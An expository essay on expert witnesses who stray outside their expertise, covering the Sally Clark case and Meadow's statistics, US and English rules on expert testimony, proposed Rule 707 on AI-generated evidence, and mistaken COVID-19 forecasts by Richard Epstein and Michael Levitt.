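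### How the courts handled the figure

Clark's lawyers did not object when the prosecution introduced the figure. Her barrister challenged it in cross-examination, using other research to suggest that the study had made single cot deaths look too rare. Meadow repeated the figure in reply and compared the two deaths to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, a British horse race, and winning four years running. The arithmetic was loose, since the chance of four such wins is about 1 in 43 million. More importantly, the comparison assumed that the two deaths were nearly independent, as wins by different horses in different years are. Meadow needed to show this, because deaths in the same family may be linked.

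Professor Berry, a paediatric pathologist and one of the study's four editors, told the jury as a defence expert that simply squaring the figure was not legitimate. He also mentioned qualifications that Meadow had left out. The researchers had written that their figures took no account of other factors that might run in families, and that it would be wrong to assume that a second death was always due to maltreatment. The jurors had the table of risks but not this text.

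A specialist publicly disputed Meadow's calculation during the same trial, but none of the experts whose evidence the Court of Appeal describes was a statistician. Jurors who couldn't check the calculation themselves heard one eminent doctor say it was sound and another say it wasn't.

The judge (Mr Justice Harrison, according to Scheurer's *Convicted on Statistics?*) also tried to reduce the figure's influence. He told the jury that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics" and that one cot death in a family does not rule out another, and he reminded them of Berry's objections. His warning, as the Court of Appeal quotes it, did not explain why even a correct figure would be little help in deciding whether Clark was guilty.

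The jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two. Jurors in England do not give reasons, so nobody knows how much the figure mattered. The judges at her second appeal suspected that the racing comparison had a major effect.

At Clark's first appeal, in October 2000, the judges rejected a complaint that Meadow had gone outside his expertise, because they thought his conclusions rested firmly on the medical and circumstantial evidence. They also thought the exact figure of 1 in 73 million was unimportant, since the prosecution was making only the broad point that repeated cot deaths are very unusual. They accepted that the figure did not help decide whether two deaths that had already happened were natural, but they considered the rest of the case overwhelming and upheld the convictions. The broad point had the same defect as the figure, because repeated murders are also very unusual.

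Critics outside the courts gave clear and authoritative replies to the statistics, but far too late to help the jury. *Conviction by mathematical error?*, an early *British Medical Journal* article by Watkins, a director of public health, criticized the statistics before the Royal Statistical Society did. The Society issued its statement in October 2001, almost two years after the verdict. Its president, Peter Green (2002), followed it with a letter asking for steps to ensure that only qualified statistical experts presented such evidence.

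### Why the court quashed the convictions

The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003 because of medical test results that the jury had never heard about. Williams had sent samples from Harry's body to a laboratory, which found *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common and often harmless bacterium, in several places, including the normally sterile fluid around the brain and spinal cord. The fluid also contained white blood cells of a kind that can indicate inflammation.

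The hospital's microbiologist told Williams that the bacterium probably hadn't contributed to Harry's death. Williams left the results out of his statements for the trial, and the lawyers and other medical experts on both sides did not know the results existed. The jurors asked whether there were any blood tests for Harry, and the prosecution recalled Williams to explain. His answers were factually accurate, but he did not mention the abnormal results.

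The results came to light in hospital records after the first appeal. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back to the Court of Appeal in 2002. At the hearing, Professor Morris, a pathologist called by the defence, said that overwhelming infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death. Dr Klein, an infectious disease specialist called by the prosecution, said that neither Harry's condition before he died nor the findings afterwards fitted such an infection.

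The judges found the two equally impressive and said they would have had great difficulty choosing between them. Under English law, though, they only had to decide whether the new evidence might reasonably have affected the jury's decision, not how Harry died. They concluded that it might have, which made the conviction for Harry's murder unsafe. Without that conviction, the evidence about Christopher was too weak to support a conviction for his murder, so the judges quashed both convictions.

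The appeal judges heard no evidence about the statistics and only brief argument. They still said that the figure very likely "grossly" exaggerated the rarity of two such deaths, and that the jury should never have heard it in the way it did. The court overturned the convictions on a different ground, but said it would "in all probability" have allowed the appeal on the statistics too if the lawyers had argued the point fully.

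The prosecution did not ask for a retrial, mainly because it was too late to do the further tests that the results should have prompted. The judges doubted that any jury could now be sure that either boy had been murdered.

Williams, unlike Meadow, failed within his own field, as a pathologist reporting on a post-mortem examination. Even if the jurors had discounted every claim an expert made outside their field, they would not have known that the results were missing.

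### The disciplinary case against Meadow

Clark's father complained about Meadow to the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. In July 2005 a GMC panel found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and ordered his name removed from the medical register. Marcovitch quotes the panel's reasons in *Some relief for expert witnesses*. The panel found no deliberate failure to do his best, but said he had gone beyond his competence by "straying into the area of statistics" without revealing how little he understood of it. It also thought his worldwide reputation gave him a special responsibility to take care. DiPaolo objects to experts trespassing on other fields for much the same reason.

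Meadow told the GMC that he had been quoting the statistics, not pretending to be a statistician. CAUSEweb's *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statisitcian* grants that this is partly true, because he got the figure from the study. But his defence would be stronger if he had also quoted the study's caveats. He also went beyond quoting the figure by defending it under cross-examination and adding the racing comparison himself.

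In February 2006 Mr Justice Collins of the High Court overturned the panel's decision. He held that Meadow had made an honest mistake, had not hidden where the figure came from, and had never claimed to be an expert in statistics. Meadow had expected the other side to challenge his evidence and the trial to expose any errors. That was a reasonable expectation, but Clark lost her first appeal even though Berry's objection and the judge's warning were both on record.

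Collins also protected expert witnesses from disciplinary proceedings over their evidence, unless the judge who heard it, or an appeal court, referred them to their professional body. He thought honest evidence given in good faith would normally not justify a referral. His ruling extended an existing immunity, as the Court of Appeal's *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006) explains, because people already could not sue a witness over evidence given in court.

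The Court of Appeal ruled on both points in October 2006. According to the Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006), it rejected the immunity, so expert witnesses still have to answer to their professional regulators. But by two to one, it agreed with Collins that Meadow was not guilty of serious professional misconduct. Peacock and Foster (2006), in *Expert immunity after GMC v Meadow*, attribute the majority's view to his good faith and the absence of wilful failure. Sir Anthony Clarke, who dissented, also accepted that Meadow had not meant to mislead anyone, but thought his conduct was serious professional misconduct.

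An expert who speaks outside his field in good faith can therefore face disciplinary proceedings, although his honesty may count heavily in his favour. The majority also said that removing Meadow from the register would have been the wrong penalty even if he had been guilty. By then the GMC was no longer asking for his removal.

Meadow's error at the Clark trial was a poor guide to the quality of his medical evidence in other cases. In December 2006 a High Court judge finished reviewing a case from six years earlier, in which Meadow had said that a mother had probably smothered her four-month-old son. The parents had won the review after his statistics in the Clark case were criticised. LCCSA's *Paediatrician in baby death case vindicated after six years* (2006) reports that the judge concluded no criticism of Meadow's role could be sustained.

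## How courts keep expert witnesses within their field

The jurors at Sally Clark's trial had to decide for themselves how far to trust a paediatrician's statistics. Judges in the United States and in England and Wales can also stop an expert from giving an opinion, for instance because the expert doesn't know enough about the subject.

### Why judges don't leave it to the jury

Most witnesses can testify only to what they saw or heard, and jurors have long experience of judging such people. An expert can also give opinions about events she didn't witness, using methods unfamiliar to the jurors. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the basis of most current American law on experts, the US Supreme Court quoted another judge's warning that expert evidence can be "both powerful and quite misleading" because it is hard to evaluate.

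Jurors also hear only the experts whom the parties choose to call. Suppose, as before, that experts assert 80% of the true claims in their field and 10% of the false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. A party consults ten of them, who reach their views independently, and calls one who agrees with it. If the party's claim is true, it will almost certainly find a supporter. If the claim is false, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The fact that the party found a supporter therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, even if that expert is honest and well within her field. Jurors rarely learn how many experts the party consulted.

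A judge may not learn this either, but she can make the witness explain the method before any juror hears the conclusion, and an appeal court can review the judge's decision. The drawback is that excluding testimony discounts it completely, even when doubtful jurors would have given it a little weight.

### Rule 702

The main rule on expert witnesses in US federal courts is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whose current text took effect in December 2023 (Trial Magazine, 2025). It requires a witness to be "qualified as an expert by knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", and doesn't use the word "field". Any one of the five qualifications can be enough, so a mechanic who left school at sixteen may qualify to testify about brakes.

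The proponent, meaning the party that calls the expert, must then show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- (a) The expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. An opinion fails this test if the jurors know as much about the matter as the witness does.
- (b) The testimony rests on enough facts or data. A good doctor who has read one page of a patient's records may fail here.
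- (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. An analyst can run a sound test and then claim far more certainty than the test can give.

The wording about what the proponent must show is new, but the law review article *Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2023) says the proponent always had to persuade the judge that the evidence was reliable. Many judges had nevertheless treated gaps in an expert's data or method as something for jurors to weigh. In a memorandum quoted in the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules*, the chair of the committee that drafts these rules gave one explanation, which was that the general rule on admitting evidence didn't state a standard of proof and *Daubert* mentioned the standard only in a footnote.

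Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that an expert's method is reliable. If she asks only whether a reasonable juror could accept it, she will probably let the jury hear the expert. Under the amended rule, she has to decide for herself whether the method is reliable, and 40% isn't enough. In its note, quoted in Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023*, the committee describes the change as a clarification of how the standard applies to the three reliability requirements, which date from 2000.

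The 2023 amendment also changed clause (d), which used to require that the expert had applied the methods reliably and now requires that her opinion reflect a reliable application. Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account, traces part of the amendment's history to concern about forensic witnesses who overstated their results. Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic science for the president's scientific advisers, asked the committee to write a note setting standards for forensic testimony. When he learned that a note could only accompany a change to a rule, he asked whether the committee could "change a comma" so that it could add one.

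### Good credentials and a bad method

A judge applying Rule 702 has to ask whether the witness is qualified on the subject and whether their method is reliable. The Supreme Court's two best-known cases on experts were about the method.

In *Daubert*, the families of two children with birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Their eight experts, who had impressive credentials, relied on animal studies, comparisons of chemical structure and a reanalysis of human studies that had not found that the drug caused birth defects. The lower courts rejected this evidence because other scientists didn't generally accept the methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could no longer be the only test. It told judges to also consider whether anyone had tested the theory, whether it had gone through peer review, how often the technique went wrong, and what standards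 controlled its use. It sent the case back, and in 1995 the appeal court excluded the experts again.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the *Daubert* reliability test to experts who aren't scientists. A tyre on the Carmichael family's minivan had failed in 1993, causing a serious accident, and the family's expert, Dennis Carlson, blamed a defect. According to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court in the case, he had two degrees in mechanical engineering and had spent ten years as a research engineer at Michelin. The trial judge excluded his testimony. The appeal court reversed that decision because it thought *Daubert* applied only to scientific testimony, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The Manhattan Institute's *Tires, Bees and Expertise* reports that the justices were unanimous that technical experts must meet the reliability test too.

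Carlson inspected tyres by eye and hand for four signs that the driver had run them underinflated or overloaded. If he didn't find at least two, he concluded that the tyre was defective. The Carmichaels' tyre was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures. Carlson found some traces of the signs but judged them too slight to count. He couldn't say whether the tyre had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. The Supreme Court saw no evidence that other tyre experts used his two-sign rule, and it upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony.

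Nobody had doubted Carlson's qualifications. Tyres were his field, so a juror who discounted experts only when they left their field would have given his testimony full weight.

### Beekeepers and engineers

Guy (1994) gives the most useful treatment of whether a witness is qualified, in *Berry v. City of Detroit*, an opinion for another federal appeal court. In 1987 a Detroit police officer confronted Lee Berry at his family's home after some traffic offences and shot him in the back during the struggle that followed. Berry's mother sued the officer and the city, partly on the theory that Detroit had helped to cause the shooting by so rarely punishing officers for improper ones.

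Her witness on this was Frederick Postill, who had degrees in sociology and education. He had been a deputy sheriff and then an elected sheriff for four years, and later developed training standards for sheriffs at the Justice Department and ran a consultancy. The trial judge accepted him as an expert in "proper police policies and practices". Postill told the jurors that the city's record amounted to deliberate indifference, and they awarded six million dollars.

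The appeal court reversed the judgment against the city of Detroit. Judge Guy wrote that there was no such field as police policies and practices. He compared the label to calling a lawyer an expert in "the law", when a divorce lawyer knows no more about patents than anyone else. Postill, the expert witness, had to say whether weak discipline of some officers would make another of Detroit's 5,000 officers more likely to shoot, and nothing in his career showed that he knew the answer.

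Guy illustrated this with bumblebees. An aeronautical engineer who had never seen a bumblebee might still help jurors understand how one flies, because the principles of flight apply widely. A beekeeper with no scientific training could tell them whether bumblebees always take off into the wind, provided he had watched enough of them do it. Postill had no theory of police discipline, so he could have qualified only through experience, like the beekeeper. He might, for example, have shown that improper use of force fell in his own department after he tightened discipline, but he offered no such evidence. Guy noted that the only discipline Postill's evidence mentioned was what he had received himself, having been fired twice as a deputy.

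Guy's test is whether a witness's qualifications give him a foundation "to answer a specific question". The test is close to Ballantyne's idea that a field is a set of questions, and it makes job titles much less important. The engineer would be the one outside his field if the question were which direction the bee chooses.

*Berry* has limits as an example. The jurors heard Postill's testimony before an appeals court ruled that they shouldn't have. The court also thought his evidence was too weak to support the verdict even if it was admissible, so the city would probably have won without the ruling on his qualifications.

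A clearer case of a real expert leaving his field is *Wheeling Pittsburgh Steel v. Beelman River Terminals* (2001). A flood had damaged steel in a riverside warehouse, and a hydrologist testified about how a warehouse operator should have behaved. The appeal court found him eminently qualified to discuss flood risk, but held that the trial judge should not have let him testify about safe warehousing, in which he had neither training nor experience. The jurors might easily have missed the difference, because all his testimony concerned a flood.

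### A prison doctor on heart failure

Another appeal court used Guy's test in *Gayton v. McCoy* (2010) to let a specialist from a neighbouring field testify. A woman with heart disease had died in an Illinois jail. Her estate's expert was a physician specializing in prison medicine, and the trial judge barred him from discussing the cause of death, partly because he wasn't a cardiologist.

The appeal court considered his opinions separately. It agreed that he couldn't testify that her heart medication would have saved her, because he knew too little about the drugs and their effect on her condition. But he also wanted to testify that her repeated vomiting, combined with a diuretic, might have contributed to her dangerously fast heartbeat and her death. The court thought a doctor needed no special training in cardiology to know this, and ruled that the jury should have been allowed to hear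 it. Watson takes the same view of overlapping fields in hospitals.

Federal judges tend to draw these boundaries broadly. The order in *Crouch et al v. John Jewell Aircraft* repeats a common statement that rejecting expert testimony is "the exception rather than the rule". Opposing lawyers try to narrow the boundaries. In the Eastern District of Michigan, for example, a manufacturer argued that a mechanical engineer was not qualified to testify about climbing sticks. A lawyer can make almost any expert look unqualified by describing the question narrowly enough, or qualified by describing it as broadly as Postill's lawyer did.

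Appeal courts can't remove much of this uncertainty. Since *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), they have overturned a trial judge's decision on an expert only if the judge abused her discretion. Two judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same borderline witness and both be upheld.

### States that fix the field by law

Some state legislatures have set much stricter rules for medical malpractice suits. In Michigan, an expert who testifies about how a specialist should have treated a patient must practise the same specialty. If the defendant is board-certified in it, the expert must be too. The expert must also have spent most of his working time in the previous year practising or teaching that specialty. In *Hamilton v. Kuligowski* (2006), the state's Supreme Court rejected a board-certified internist as a witness against another board-certified internist because the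 witness spent most of his time treating infectious diseases.

These laws are sensible because a malpractice case usually depends on what a competent doctor in the defendant's position would have done, and a specialist at a research hospital may expect too much of a doctor in a busy emergency department. A fixed rule is also more predictable than a judge's impression of whether two fields are close enough, and makes it harder for a party to shop around for a distant specialist who will criticize any doctor.

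Because the rule goes by a doctor's specialty, it can exclude an expert who knows more about the treatment than doctors in that specialty do. In *Nicholas v. Mynster* (2013), a man with carbon monoxide poisoning sued an emergency doctor and a family doctor in New Jersey for not sending him for hyperbaric oxygen, which patients breathe in a pressurized chamber. His expert, Lindell Weaver, had led one of the best-known randomized trials of this treatment for carbon monoxide poisoning. But Weaver specialized in internal medicine and critical care, not emergency or family medicine, so the state's Supreme Court held that he couldn't testify about the standard of care.

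New Jersey's law discounted Weaver's expertise far too much. Under Guy's test, he would have been qualified to testify at least about when the treatment helps. He might have known less about what doctors in the defendants' positions normally do, but a judge could have limited his testimony to the first subject, as the court did in *Gayton*.

### England and Wales

English judges usually apply a test from *R v Bonython*, a 1984 South Australian case. The judge first asks whether the subject is suitable for expert evidence. Jurors must be unable to form a sound judgment on it without help, and it must belong to a body of knowledge or experience that is organized or recognized enough to be reliable. The judge then asks whether the witness has learned enough about the subject, through study or experience, for their opinion to be of value. Like Rule 702, the test doesn't require a particular degree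 or profession.

English courts long applied tests for expert evidence loosely. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that judges were admitting expert evidence too readily in criminal trials and proposed a statutory reliability test. The government declined to legislate, but in 2014 the courts adopted much of the proposal through their own rules and practice directions.

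The current Criminal Practice Directions list factors for judges to consider when assessing reliability. Most would be familiar to an American judge, including the quality of the data, the validity of the methods and whether other specialists have reviewed the work. One factor is how far the opinion relies on material outside the expert's field. This would help a judge with a hybridized question, where the witness is qualified on part of the answer and has taken the rest from another field.

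Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules also requires experts themselves to give opinions only within their area of expertise, to define that area in their reports and again in the witness box, and to tell the court when answering a question would take them outside it. These duties override any they owe to the side that pays them. Rule 702 has no equivalent, so when an American expert strays outside her field, it is mostly up to a lawyer or judge to stop her.

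Making the expert responsible is sensible, because she usually knows better than anyone else in the courtroom what she has studied. But the duty works only if she notices that a question has moved outside her field, and Ballantyne expects many experts who stray outside their field not to notice. English civil courts had recognized a similar duty by 1993, in litigation over the ship *Ikarian Reefer*, six years before Meadow gave evidence.

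### Whether the safeguards work

Most research on judges as gatekeepers has tested how well they understand scientific methods. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 American state trial judges about the *Daubert* factors. Most supported the gatekeeping role, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability or of error rates. They understood peer review and general acceptance much better, perhaps because both let a judge rely on what scientists think.

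Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about her research. In some versions the study was sound, and in others it had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed study as the sound one. They were reading a short summary with no lawyer to point out the flaw, so they would probably do better in a real hearing.

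Judges also don't seem to screen all parties' experts equally. Risinger (2000) reviewed federal decisions after *Daubert* and found that civil defendants won most of their challenges to the other side's experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost theirs. The prosecution's experts may have been more reliable on average, but that is hard to reconcile with what researchers later found in the transcripts of trials that ended in wrongful convictions.

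In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court relied on cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful jury instructions to deal with evidence that is "shaky but admissible". Experiments with mock jurors give mixed support for relying on cross-examination. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) found that even a scientifically informed cross-examination did little to help people tell a good study from a bad one. In Austin and Kovera (2015), jurors gave less credit to a study without a control group after the cross-examination taught them why a control group matters. A lawyer may have to explain the principle as well as point out the mistake, and few lawyers are trained to do that.

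In real trials, the opposing lawyer may not challenge an expert who goes too far. Garrett and Neufeld (2009) read the transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts had testified for the prosecution against people whom courts later exonerated. In 82 of them (60%), an analyst had drawn conclusions that the science didn't support. Defence lawyers seldom cross-examined the analysts about these conclusions and rarely had an expert of their own. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often safeguards fail in general, because wrongful convictions are bound to include many trials where they failed. Most of these trials also took place before *Daubert*.

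Cross-examination can work very well when the lawyer has evidence to confront the expert with. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer whom 3M hired after a fatal factory explosion in Houston. The day before he was due to testify under oath, the other side received 14,000 pages of documents and found traces of ChatGPT in them. During questioning, he produced about 350 pages of his ChatGPT conversations, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later assigned 30% of the fault to 3M, though nobody can say how much his evidence affected that decision.

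Cross-examination was also useful in *Berry*. Postill had told the jurors that the city should have disciplined an officer for a particular shooting, and only the city's questions revealed that the officer had been shot twice before he fired. The jurors still found against the city. Guy suspected that they wanted a defendant who could afford to pay, so the verdict doesn't show that they believed Postill.

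None of these experiments or surveys measured whether judges and jurors notice when an expert testifies outside her field. Judges may well be better at noticing this than at evaluating research methods, because they can compare a witness's career with the question a lawyer wants to ask. But the judge in Postill's trial had heard about the witness's whole career and still accepted him as an expert.

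### Machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might avoid it by offering a computer system's output without an expert. For example, a technician could type in a question, print the answer and read it to the jury. The technician isn't giving an opinion, and perhaps nobody in the courtroom knows whether the system is reliable. If an expert uses the same system to reach her own conclusion, Rule 702 already covers her.

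In May 2025 the federal committee on evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. According to the legal blogger Bexis (2025), the proposed rule covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The court could admit such evidence only if it met the requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d). National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* adds that the published version exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales.

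Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, counts 59 written comments on the proposal by the deadline, of which three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. The American Association for Justice, for example, worried that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts already admit routinely.

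Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One witness in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law up to January and found no attempt to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert. The Department of Justice also thought the rule premature. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May that defenders were already seeing evidence of this kind. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but she worried about people feeding that copy into an AI tool to work out who was connected to whom. Her experience is compatible with the witness's search result, because published decisions cover only a small part of what happens in criminal cases.

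The committee revised the text at its May 2026 meeting. The new draft applies to "a product of artificial intelligence" and sets out the four requirements in full: the evidence must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably, but in exceptional circumstances the court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The proponent must also give the other side reasonable notice. The draft drops the exception for simple instruments and does not cover facts that a court can accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps, the committee's example.

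The expert who satisfies the judge does not have to appear before the jury, so jurors might see the machine's output without anyone being cross-examined about it. The committee considered requiring an expert at trial but preferred the more flexible version. In its draft note, the committee admits that the lack of cross-examination is a concern and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

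Rule 707 is not in force, and may never be. The committee decided in May not to publish the revised draft for comment until it had heard from technical experts and trial lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee held its expert panels in Boston on 15 October. Speakers there struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Afterwards, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

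Both versions of the rule adopt the four lettered clauses of Rule 702 but omit its opening words, which require a witness to be qualified, so neither requires judges to consider a field of expertise. The omission is understandable, because an AI system has no career or training like a person's for a judge to compare with the question. The draft note instead directs judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, and whether its training data represent the relevant population. It also warns against using a system for a purpose its makers didn't intend. A party offering a facial recognition match from blurred car park footage would therefore need evidence that the program works on such footage, and good results on passport photographs might not be enough. Guy wanted the same kind of evidence from Postill, whose long experience of police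 work provided almost no evidence of how discipline affects shootings.

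## Outsiders in the COVID-19 pandemic

Judges can keep an expert away from a jury, but nobody could screen experts for the public in early 2020, when a new coronavirus was spreading and even specialists knew little about it. Two eminent outsiders, a law professor and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, predicted far fewer deaths than specialists feared, and were badly wrong. Around the same time, a group led by a physicist correctly told the World Health Organization (WHO) that it had misunderstood how the virus travels.

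### Richard Epstein's estimate

On 16 March 2020 Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, published an essay with the Hoover Institution (2020), a research institute at Stanford University. He thought COVID-19 would probably kill fewer than 50,000 people worldwide. He expected about 500 deaths in total in the United States, where 67 people had died by then.

Epstein objected that in the usual models each infected person infected 2.3 others, "seemingly without end". He expected the spread to slow as people washed their hands and kept their distance. He also thought the virus would reach the most vulnerable people first, leaving a more resistant population. He argued that the virus itself would grow weaker because, once people were careful, strains that killed their hosts quickly would die out while milder ones survived.

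Epstein was right that frightened people change their behaviour, but specialists had not overlooked this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Heterodoxy in an Emergency*, a law blog post by an admirer of Epstein, reports a data scientist's objection that good epidemiological models already let the infection rate fall over time. Epstein's argument from natural selection was weaker, because people usually pass this virus on before they are seriously ill, and those who die do so weeks later, so a deadly strain loses few chances to spread. The New Yorker printed specialists' replies with its interview of Epstein, and one specialist denied there was any evidence that strong and weak strains were circulating.

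Epstein also misread the death figures. New York had recorded only two deaths after two weeks, and he took this as a sign that the virus was less dangerous than people believed. But even a dangerous virus would cause few deaths at first, because people die some time after they are infected. If infections double every three days and deaths occur 18 days after infection, the epidemic doubles six times in that interval. Today's deaths then come from an epidemic that was one sixty-fourth of its present size.

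The US toll passed 500 in about a week. In his next column for the Hoover Institution, Epstein admitted that his two totals were inconsistent and suggested 2,000 to 2,500 American deaths. Around the same time, he told a journalist that 500 had been "a stupid gaffe" and that he should have written 5,000, according to Reason's *Richard Epstein Cops to a 'Stupid Gaffe' in Controversial Coronavirus Essay*. On 6 April, with 9,655 Americans dead, he retracted the numbers in a revised essay for the Hoover Institution (2020), but he kept the argument and still thought the standard models' estimates were far too high. By 23 April the US toll had reached 50,000, his original figure for the whole world, as Legal Planet's *Richard Epstein Strikes Again* (2020) pointed out.

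The official US toll eventually passed 1.1 million, about 2,200 times his first estimate. The slip he admitted explains a factor of ten, and the remaining factor of 220 has to come from his reasoning. In his correction of 24 March, he had also called his revised figure far more accurate than the common claim that a million Americans could die. That claim turned out to be close, though partly by luck, since the deaths occurred over several years in which vaccines and new variants also appeared.

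Epstein did not think he was outside his field. The Faculty Lounge's *Cross Examining Richard Epstein* (2020) quotes him telling the New Yorker, "I'm trained in all of these things", and citing forty years of work on evolutionary theory in relation to law. According to Reason, he had no background in medicine or epidemiology, though he had worked on research about the spread of AIDS. Ballantyne expects trespassers to argue most often that their skills transfer. Epstein made this defence, but he had no record of forecasting epidemics to support it.

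Reason quotes the Washington Post's report that conservatives close to President Trump and "numerous administration officials" were circulating Richard Epstein's essay. It is hard to tell whether the essay changed any decision, because Trump had chosen to play down the virus as early as February, as Dorf on Law's *Richard Epstein's Laffer Curve of Death* (2020) notes. The essay may mainly have given officials a professor's reasons for something they already wanted to believe, even though specialists publicly rejected his argument within two weeks.

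### Michael Levitt's curve

Michael Levitt, a structural biologist at Stanford, shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of complex chemical systems. He told The Stanford Daily that he began studying the coronavirus figures in late January 2020, when no one else was looking at them. Political Wire's *Nobel Laureate Predicts Quicker Coronavirus Recovery* (2020) quotes a Los Angeles Times report that he correctly calculated that China would get through the worst of its outbreak long before many health experts had predicted.

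Levitt relied on the Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that he and his colleagues describe in *Predicting the Trajectory of Any COVID19 Epidemic From the Best Straight Line*:

G(t) = N exp(−exp(−(t − T)/U))

Here G(t) is the total number of cases or deaths by day t, N is the final total, T is the day on which the daily number peaks, and U sets how slowly the epidemic fades. On day T the total has reached N/e, or about 37% of its final value. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line:

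−ln(ln(N/G(t))) = (t − T)/U

A forecaster can try different values of N until the data best fit a straight line, then extend the line to see when the epidemic will be nearly over.

This assumes that growth keeps slowing at the same pace. If U is 20 days, the total grows by 5% a day on day T, 1.8% a day 20 days later, and 0.7% a day 20 days after that. The formula doesn't account for why growth slowed. If it slowed because people stayed at home, it may speed up when they go out again, and the estimate of N will then be far too low. China's outbreak didn't test this weakness, because the government kept extremely strict controls in place until the outbreak was nearly over.

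Other researchers found the same curve useful for shorter forecasts. *Empirical model for short-time prediction of COVID-19 spreading* reports that fitting it at three times during China's outbreak gave three different sets of parameter values, which approached the right ones only as more data came in. Villanueva, Conesa and colleagues (2024), in *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases allow accurate 2-week predictions of COVID-19*, made accurate forecasts two weeks ahead.

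On 25 July 2020, Levitt announced on Twitter that COVID-19 in the United States would be "done" in four weeks, with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. The toll had passed 144,000 the day before, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by KFF Health News, and the country was again recording about 1,000 deaths a day. Four more weeks at that rate would bring the toll to about 172,000, so his forecast could hold only if daily deaths started falling almost at once.

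Levitt had predicted that the American epidemic would end within four weeks with fewer than 170,000 deaths, but the toll passed that number in mid-August. He had defined the end as the point when deaths from all causes returned to normal. When the four weeks were up, he told UnHerd (2020), a British website, that about 5,000 more Americans than usual were still dying each week. He thought his mistake was giving a number instead of a range. But he also said he didn't expect a winter wave "of any substance", and January 2021 became the deadliest month of the American epidemic. A wider range around the same curve would hardly have prepared anyone for the winter wave.

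An epidemiologist might have been more cautious than Levitt about why the spread was slowing. He believed that an epidemic would stop once only 15% of people had caught the virus, Times Higher Education reported in July 2020. In the simplest model, cases start to fall when the share of people who are immune reaches 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 2.3, that share is 57%. Levitt thought the early slowdown pointed to some kind of prior immunity, but people avoiding each other would also slow the spread, and case totals alone can't separate the two explanations.

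More than 750,000 people had watched UnHerd's first interview with Levitt on YouTube. In an open letter to him in Stanford's student newspaper, Harris (2020) counted 76,100 Twitter followers and noted that he advertised his Nobel Prize in his username. Randy Schekman, who won the 2013 prize in medicine, thought Levitt had every right to controversial ideas but that a laureate's word had undue influence once he moved from data to public policy.

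Levitt told Times Higher Education that he regretted the July forecast but not his scepticism (*‘No regrets’ over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt*, 2023). He insisted that his view would prove much more accurate than that of Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College London epidemiologist who had warned that 2.2 million Americans could die if nobody took preventive action. The official death toll was more than six times Levitt's figure and about half of Ferguson's, although people did take preventive action.

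### Whose subject was lockdown?

How many people a virus will kill is mainly a question for epidemiologists, but whether governments should close schools and businesses is a hybridized question, one that needs several fields. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy makes a good case that Epstein was qualified to address part of it. Ferguson had estimated that Britain could have 500,000 deaths with no intervention, and later projected about 20,000 under the government's new policy. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because frightened people stay at home without being ordered to. To judge a lockdown, a government needs to know how much the order adds to what people would do voluntarily, and what it costs. The post treats this as a problem in law and economics, "well within Epstein's expertise".

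Epstein's competence on that part wasn't enough to make his policy advice sound, because the advice also depended on his forecast. He wanted governments to protect high-risk people and leave others freer, which was much more attractive if the virus was going to kill 5,000 Americans than if it might kill a million. Reason reported that epidemiologists also warned it would be impossible to isolate the old for long while the virus spread among everyone else.

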